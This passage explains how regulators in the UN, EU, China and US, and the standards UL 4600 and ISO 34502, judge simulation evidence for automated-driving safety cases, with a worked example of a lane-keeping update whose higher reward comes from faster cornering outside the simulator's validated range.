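| Usability | Do the people running it have the training they need? | Testers know which tyre settings belong to which car |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this system and the conditions in which the system will drive? | Engineers checked it on motorway bends, at motorway speeds |

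Under this procedure, an authority accepts a simulator for a stated use and within stated limits. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the simulation software vendor rFpro, says the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to document the simulator's scope, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. A June 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would add a paragraph requiring them to state the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain separately.

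The UN texts do not specify how close the agreement must be. In May 2026, France held a workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, with the automated driving text as the preferred model. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the matters the participants still had to agree on.

### Rules in the EU, China and the United States

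The European Commission has had such a procedure since 2022. Its Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which drive without a supervising human, and includes criteria for assessing results from virtual tools. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on the assessment. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. By the zero-failure rule, showing this on the road alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h. Manufacturers therefore have to rely largely on simulation and argument before launch.

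Xiao reports that China published its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 in August 2026 and that it applies from 1 July 2027. At a UN session in January 2026, China's representative said that the country's regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. A draft revision of Chinese traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while the system is driving.

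The United States has no comparable federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects afterwards. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on the global text, including on possible conflicts with US standards. Adoption by the UN forum does not make the text US law, because each country must first take it through its own rule-making process and may decide not to incorporate it.

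### UL 4600 and ISO 34502

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in the United States in 2020, gives more detail on how to build the safety case for an autonomous product. Under the standard, the developer should state each safety claim, back it with evidence, and explain why the evidence supports it. If a claim rests on simulation, the developer also has to justify relying on the simulator. After launch, the developer tracks safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment but sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test distance.

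ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, covers the choice of test scenarios. It groups dangerous situations by whether the difficulty lies in perception, traffic or vehicle control. For lane keeping, examples could be low sun on the markings, a car cutting in, and a gust of wind on a wet bend. Under the standard, the system should avoid collisions that a developer can reasonably foresee and that a competent, careful driver could prevent. The test results can serve as evidence in a safety case of the kind UL 4600 describes. The standard partly addresses Sifakis's complaint about coverage because it provides a systematic list of scenarios, but it offers no proof that the list is complete.

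### A lane-keeping update with 10% more reward

If a developer retrains a lane-keeping policy and its average simulated return rises by 10%, the developer must first determine whether these rules treat the system as driver assistance or automated driving. If the driver supervises at all times, the UN rules for driver control assistance apply in countries that use them. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, keeps the driver responsible and includes an annex on the credibility of virtual tools. If the car does all the driving on a motorway, the rules for automated systems apply. In the United States, the developer would self-certify the vehicle in either case.

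A higher reward does not count as evidence of safety under any of these rules or standards. The developer can mention the reward when describing training, but the safety case needs a claim about driving, such as that the car unintentionally leaves its lane less than once per 100,000 km on dry and wet motorways.

The next step is to find out where the extra reward came from. Suppose the old policy took a 200 m radius bend at 20 m/s, and the new one takes it at 22 m/s because the reward favours a higher speed. The sideways acceleration, v²/R, rises 21%, from 2.0 to 2.42 m/s². If engineers checked the simulator only up to 2.0 m/s², the new policy takes the car outside the range in which the simulator's results are credible. They have to repeat the paired drives at the higher speed before using any simulated results for these bends.

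Suppose engineers compare paired real and simulated drives, and the car's lane positions differ by less than 20 cm in 95% of the pairs. In simulated tests that the developers have not seen, each run several times, the new policy never comes closer than 30 cm to the line. Allowing for the simulator's error leaves a margin of 10 cm on most drives. If the old policy had a margin of 25 cm by the same calculation, the update would have cut the margin by more than half while raising the reward. In the 5% of drives with larger errors, the car could cross the line, and the engineers would have to examine those drives individually.

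Track tests can then cover situations too dangerous for public roads, such as a sudden steering fault on a wet bend. Road driving is still needed to support the claimed rate. By the zero-failure rule, 300,000 km without a lane departure would support it with 95% confidence, and 100 supervised test cars driving 500 km a day would cover that distance in six days. The tests must include the right share of wet roads and bends, and the safety drivers need a rule for counting departures they prevent. Showing that the update reduces injuries would take millions of kilometres, so the developer would have to monitor injuries after release.

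If the simulator ranks versions reliably, the developer could use fewer tests to support the weaker claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. Xiaomi's six policies would not be enough to establish that the ranking is reliable, even for Xiaomi, because the two faults reported did not include lane departures.

### Objections to the rules

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the draft's benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. In the lane-keeping example, nobody has specified how often such a driver drifts over the line. One manufacturer could choose 100,000 km between lane departures and another 10,000 km, and each could present its figure as the human standard.

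Consumer Reports also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under the American system. A developer that writes the argument, chooses the simulator and decides whether the result is good enough has little reason to look for drives where simulated results differ from those on the road. The organisation wants independent assessment and, once vehicles are sold, reports of the distance driven as well as the crashes. Without the distance, a regulator cannot calculate a crash rate or check the simulated rate against it.

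Sifakis, who advises a Chinese robotaxi operator, made a similar criticism in the interview with Xiao. He said the American reliance on companies' own statistics leaves no clear rules for how companies prove safety. He thinks China's rules and compliance tests may slow development but will be an advantage in the long run.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules but described them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the start of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group plans at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.
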